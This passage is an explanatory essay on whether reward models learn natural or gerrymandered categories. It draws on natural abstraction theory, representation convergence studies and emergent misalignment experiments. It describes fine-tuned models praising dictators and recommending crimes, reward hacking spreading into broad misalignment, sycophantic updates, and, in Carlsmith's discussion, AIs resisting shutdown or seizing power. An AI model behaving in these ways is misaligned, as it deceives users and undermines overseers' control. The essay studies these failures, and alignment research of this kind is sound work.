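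Finally, people are more likely to report features that are easy to notice. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post about the goblin instruction in Codex from 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. "Goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, memorable, and easy to count with a search, but the first check included it only because one researcher had happened to see a few. A similar rise in unwarranted confidence would have no single word to search for, and each confident answer would look normal by itself.

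## Natural or gerrymandered categories: the arguments and the evidence

Goblins, length, flattery and confidence are all features with short names. Learned rewards may consist mostly of natural categories like these, which different learners find and people can describe in a few words. Or researchers may have found these features first because they were easy to name, while other parts of the score follow boundaries that nobody could describe.

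The optimistic view combines three claims that need different evidence. The *representation* claim is that networks trained to predict the world come to represent the categories people care about, such as honesty or harm. The *targeting* claim is that reward training makes the score track the intended category rather than another that also fits the data. The *robustness* claim is that this tracking holds when a policy optimises against the score. A network could represent honesty perfectly while its reward tracked sounding honest, and a reward that tracked honesty on ordinary text could still fail on text that a policy found by searching for high scores.

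### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth asks whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI with human values without any special technique. His first example is a simulation of every molecule in a forest, which contains all the information about the trees but doesn't label which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks, however, often have a single unit or direction that responds to trees.

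Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about a thing matters far away from it. Noise wipes out the effects of each molecule's exact position before they reach someone across a field, but that person can still tell that a tree is there. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different networks should arrive at the same summaries, because a network with limited capacity has to use them to predict distant things.

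Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Given such a representation, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training would produce an aligned system. Multiplying these gives a 7–14% chance of an aligned system, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Most of his doubt was therefore about targeting and robustness.

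The main difficulty is that any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they actually want. A learner that fits the data perfectly has learned the process that produced it, including the annotators' biases. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for this. If the learner has access to a network that already represents human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to do well. The data would have to be good enough to favour human values over cruder rules, but not so good that the learner could pick up the details of the rating process. Wentworth grants that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

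A rough calculation shows how a learner could come to favour human values as data accumulates, then switch to a model of the annotators. Suppose the learner picks the rule that minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and the labels it fails to predict. Length predicts 60% of the labels, human values predict 99%, and a full model of the annotators predicts all of them. Describing the unexplained labels then takes about 0.97 bits per pair under length, 0.08 under human values and none under the annotator model. If human values take 100 bits more to specify than length, the learner switches to them after about 110 pairs. If the annotator model takes 1,000 bits more than human values, the learner switches to it after about 12,400 pairs.

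These description lengths are invented, and gradient descent doesn't minimise description length exactly. But many preference datasets are much larger than 12,400 pairs, so the window's upper limit may matter in practice. The window has an upper limit only because the errors in the example are systematic. No model of the annotators could predict random errors.

Wentworth expected deception to be the main way this path would fail, though the deception need not be intentional. If developers try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to work, they select for seeming to work. OpenAI's user trials of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had this weakness.

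Later discussion of the essay noted that the things people value, such as health, friendship or honesty, may be natural abstractions even if "human values" as a whole is not. In the preference datasets, for example, LMArena users and HH-RLHF annotators could presumably agree on which responses were refusals, but they differed on whether refusing was good. A network can therefore learn a clear category of refusals from either group without learning how much weight refusals should have.

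### When concepts must translate

The natural abstraction hypothesis has some mathematical support. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Both agents' variables must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the variable is known. A variable satisfies *redundancy* if either observation alone determines it.

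The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both, because one can read it from either of two distant regions, and the details of the two regions are otherwise independent.

Bob's variable must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. For the converse, X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so Bob could use either as his variable, and Alice's variable must then be a function of each. Approximate versions of the theorem hold when the conditions are nearly met.

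Suppose the two observations are the first and second halves of a response. Tone is roughly redundant because either half reveals it, so any agent that fully explains the connection between the halves must have information that determines tone. Whether a solution is correct is not redundant, because the second half can contain an error even when the first half is flawless. The theorem therefore applies to tone but not to correctness, although a network may represent correctness for other reasons.

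Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the representation claim. The function that turns one agent's variable into the other's may also be complicated, so a linear probe might not find it.

### Counting the goals that fit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a much more pessimistic view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises their concern in an essay on how human-like the motivations of safe AIs need to be. In his summary, training selects for highly rewarded behaviour, but a tangle of strange, inhuman drives can produce that behaviour and could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations.

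A simple form of this argument relies on counting. A vast number of goals fit the training data, and the developers intended only one of them, so training will almost certainly produce a different one. The usual reply is that some of these goals are much more likely than others, because neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple functions.

Suppose that every extra bit in a rule's description halves its probability. If the intended rule takes 20 bits, a million wrong rules of 50 bits have only about a thousandth of its probability combined, and it would take about a billion of them to match it. But a wrong rule of 15 bits would be 32 times as likely as the intended one. The reply therefore works well against gerrymandered rules, unless an enormous number of them fit, but badly against simple wrong rules such as "longer is better".

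Carlsmith adds that pretraining changes which rules are simple. A language model learns what people mean by helpfulness and honesty before any reward training begins, so a rule can use these concepts while adding little complexity. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a comparison with natural selection, but natural selection could not have tied early humans' motives to genetic fitness in this way, because early humans had no concept of it. Carlsmith grants that a model can know a concept without being motivated by it. Pretraining also makes flattery and a confident tone easy to represent, so it makes both the intended rule and its simpler rivals easier to learn.

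He also argues that people should learn from good behaviour as well as bad. If a chatbot's strange outburst is evidence that alignment is hard, then sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that it is easier. That seems right for policies, but good behaviour is weaker evidence about reward models, because a reward model can rank ordinary pairs correctly whether it relies on quality or on something that usually accompanies it.

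### How exact the motives have to be

Carlsmith concedes that an AI optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a result roughly worthless by human standards. He also thinks it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will continue to have strange motives. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such motives apply to the AI's actions rather than the long-term future, and they only have to work on the dangerous inputs the AI actually receives.

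Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though people can alter images to fool them (adversarial examples). The comparison is less reassuring for reward models, because most photographs a classifier receives were not made to fool it, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. But Carlsmith's argument is about the finished AI. A reward model that fails under strong optimisation could still have helped to train a policy that rejects dangerous options, if developers stopped early enough. Even so, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to reject such options when they have strange drives.

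*Natural Categories Update*, a short forum post, supposes an extreme version of the representation claim, in which a trained network contains every concept that people can explain to each other with a few words or pictures. Developers could then easily point to a concept such as "paperclip", but the post still lists Goodhart's law among the unsolved problems, because naming a goal doesn't rule out all the unacceptable ways of pursuing it.

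### Do networks converge?

If categories are natural, separately trained networks should find the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, the two kinds measure the distance between items in more similar ways, and it suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

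The main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, it finds the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists. A score of 1 means all the neighbours match. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can seem more alike for two reasons that don't reflect real similarity. Some similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which picture. If chance often produces scores up to c, a raw score s becomes (s − c)/(1 −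 c), or zero if s is below c. With c at 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this compared neighbours at small scale with distances at large scale. You, Jang and colleagues instead compared each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. Larger models agreed more on which items the tree linked, so the convergence was not only local. This agreement weakened when the link lengths also had to match.

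*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision and language models agree on more than coarse similarities. In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. With 15 million items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The agreement score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the small set to 0.008 in the large one, which is still far above chance but means that almost none of the neighbours matched. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed high.

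Reward models for language all take text as input, so the mismatch between pictures and captions is weak evidence against convergence among them. The disagreement over distances may matter more, because an ordinary reward model's last layer turns a position in the representation into a score. Two networks could therefore represent the same responses as similar and still score them differently. The models built on Gemma and Llama, for example, could all score words about love and freedom, but inherited different preferences between the two.

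### Predictive features that mean nothing to people

Networks can also agree on features that people wouldn't recognise. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this using adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, for instance. They labelled each altered image with the class the classifier had mistaken it for, so the dataset looked mislabelled to a person. But a new network trained on it classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

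"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses the term non-robust features for patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a small alteration to the image can reverse. It also argues that different networks learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

Such features support predictions and different learners find them, as with natural categories, but people lack the short description that a natural category usually has. A feature shared by many reward models could be of this kind. The parallel with text is imperfect, since even the smallest edit replaces a whole token. Readers can see the edit, but may still have no idea why it changed the score.

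### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

To test targeting, researchers need data that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one. Experiments on *emergent misalignment* happen to provide such data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

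The insecure code fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "act like someone who means harm". The model partly learned the broader rule, which is a recognisable human category. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind. Zhang's team tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no meaningful difference.

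Reward hacking can have a similar effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) list reinforcement learning with reward hacking among the known causes, which MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied in November 2025. This is especially relevant to learned rewards, because a model can learn to cheat on tests without seeing any harmful text. But the effect varies in strength. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Taylor and colleagues found only weak effects or none when they fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on reward hacking.

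### A persona or a matter of format?

Nadaf looked for the broad category in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model identical responses twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a few directions for each of four subjects. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

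Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than the separate effects of training on each subject could explain. That fits the idea that the model infers what kind of speaker it is imitating, since bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one.

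However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that training would have reached the narrow rule if the broad one had been unavailable. In Nadaf's runs with insecure code, the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the original (1.8–5.2%), so the control result that defined the effect did not reproduce in this model.

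Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a general persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so distance is probably a much weaker predictor of how evil the answers to a single prompt will be. Models that were only given an evil prompt showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than switch on an evil character.

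They also compared the directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

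The learned category looks partly gerrymandered, because its boundary depends on whether bad advice appears in a sentence or a Python function. But the models generalised from medical advice to questions about other subjects, so they had learned something broader than a list of medical errors. The evidence fits a broad human category that the models apply most strongly to text resembling their training data.

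### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

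A weaker effect that was not significant could have been present at the earlier steps. Still, the stopping point mattered, as it did in the small example with length and quality, though here more training favoured the unintended feature.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning can change the weights only in a very restricted way. The data may partly explain the difference, because bad medical, financial and sporting advice tends to produce stronger effects than insecure code. The paper also calls the explanation contested and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control, which is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning can erode safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that even training models on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though training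 on the most downvoted answers caused more.

Length was also a confound in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), where training alternated between risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The model may have learned to associate safety with long answers, though the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism.

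These studies give the targeting claim qualified support. Networks sometimes learn broad, recognisable categories that the training data doesn't require, and this tendency could help a developer whose data pointed towards honesty. But which category a model learns depends on format, length and the amount of training, and most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on examples, not from training reward models on comparisons.

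### Natural, but the wrong ones

On this evidence, most known spurious features could be natural categories that the developers did not intend. The five reward models Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough check of this.

| Feature | Short description? | Shared by the five reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Mostly, but one rewards verbose solutions and four penalise them |
| Hedging | Yes | Yes, all penalise it |
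| Agreement with the user | Yes | Yes, to very different degrees |
| Position of an option | Yes | Yes, but one favours the last option and four the first |
| Resemblance to one model's writing | No | Partly, and the direction can differ |

The first four features fit the description well. The weights are less natural than the features, because separately trained models can give the same feature opposite signs. Another developer's reward model may therefore combine the same features differently.

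A reward can therefore be gerrymandered even if each of its ingredients is natural, just as an electoral district made up of whole streets can have a contorted border. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal reward, for example, citations, legal terms and length are all easy to describe, but the group of responses that score above 1 on the weighted sum of these features supports few useful predictions about legal quality.

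This distinction also affects repairs. Even a feature with a name can be hard to remove, as agreement with the user was, and correcting the weights is harder still. A combination of features can overrate a response even when no single feature is wrong, and a policy can find such combinations by trying many responses.

### Features nobody has named

The table contains only features that somebody thought to test, so it can't show that most of the score comes from natural categories. Carlsmith similarly says that human-readable findings in interpretability are subject to strong selection effects. A fairer test is to measure how much of the score the named features leave unexplained.

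The available figures leave plenty of room for gerrymandered features, though neither measures their share directly. Movva and colleagues' features left unexplained about a third of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In *Reward Under Attack*, more than half of the policy's gain in score reflected neither style nor better accuracy. These figures measure different things, and the unexplained part of each could also include intended features that the methods detect poorly, combinations of named features, or natural categories that nobody has thought of.

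Goblins are an example of the last possibility, since one word described the habit once someone noticed it. The same is true of the apologies that Huang and colleagues' policy learned to repeat. Both cases suggest that an unlisted feature may still be easy to name. But researchers are unlikely to report a feature they can't describe, so we can't tell from these cases how common nameable features are.

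Sensitivity to a particular model's style is the best current candidate for a gerrymandered feature, because nobody has a short description of what makes a text typical of, say, Qwen. The preferred styles also vary between reward models. But the measured effect was modest, and a style may be a bundle of natural features that people could name one by one, such as favourite phrases and ways of organising an answer.

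Comparing the unexplained parts of separately trained reward models' scores would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two models learn from different samples of the same preference data, and named features leave 40% of the variance in each model's scores unexplained. If the unexplained parts have a correlation of 0.75, about 30 percentage points of the variance are shared and about 10 are particular to each model. The shared part could be an unnamed natural category, a non-robust feature or a bias common to the annotators. The part that changes with the sample is a better candidate for gerrymandering, and it could still matter under optimisation even if it is small on ordinary text.
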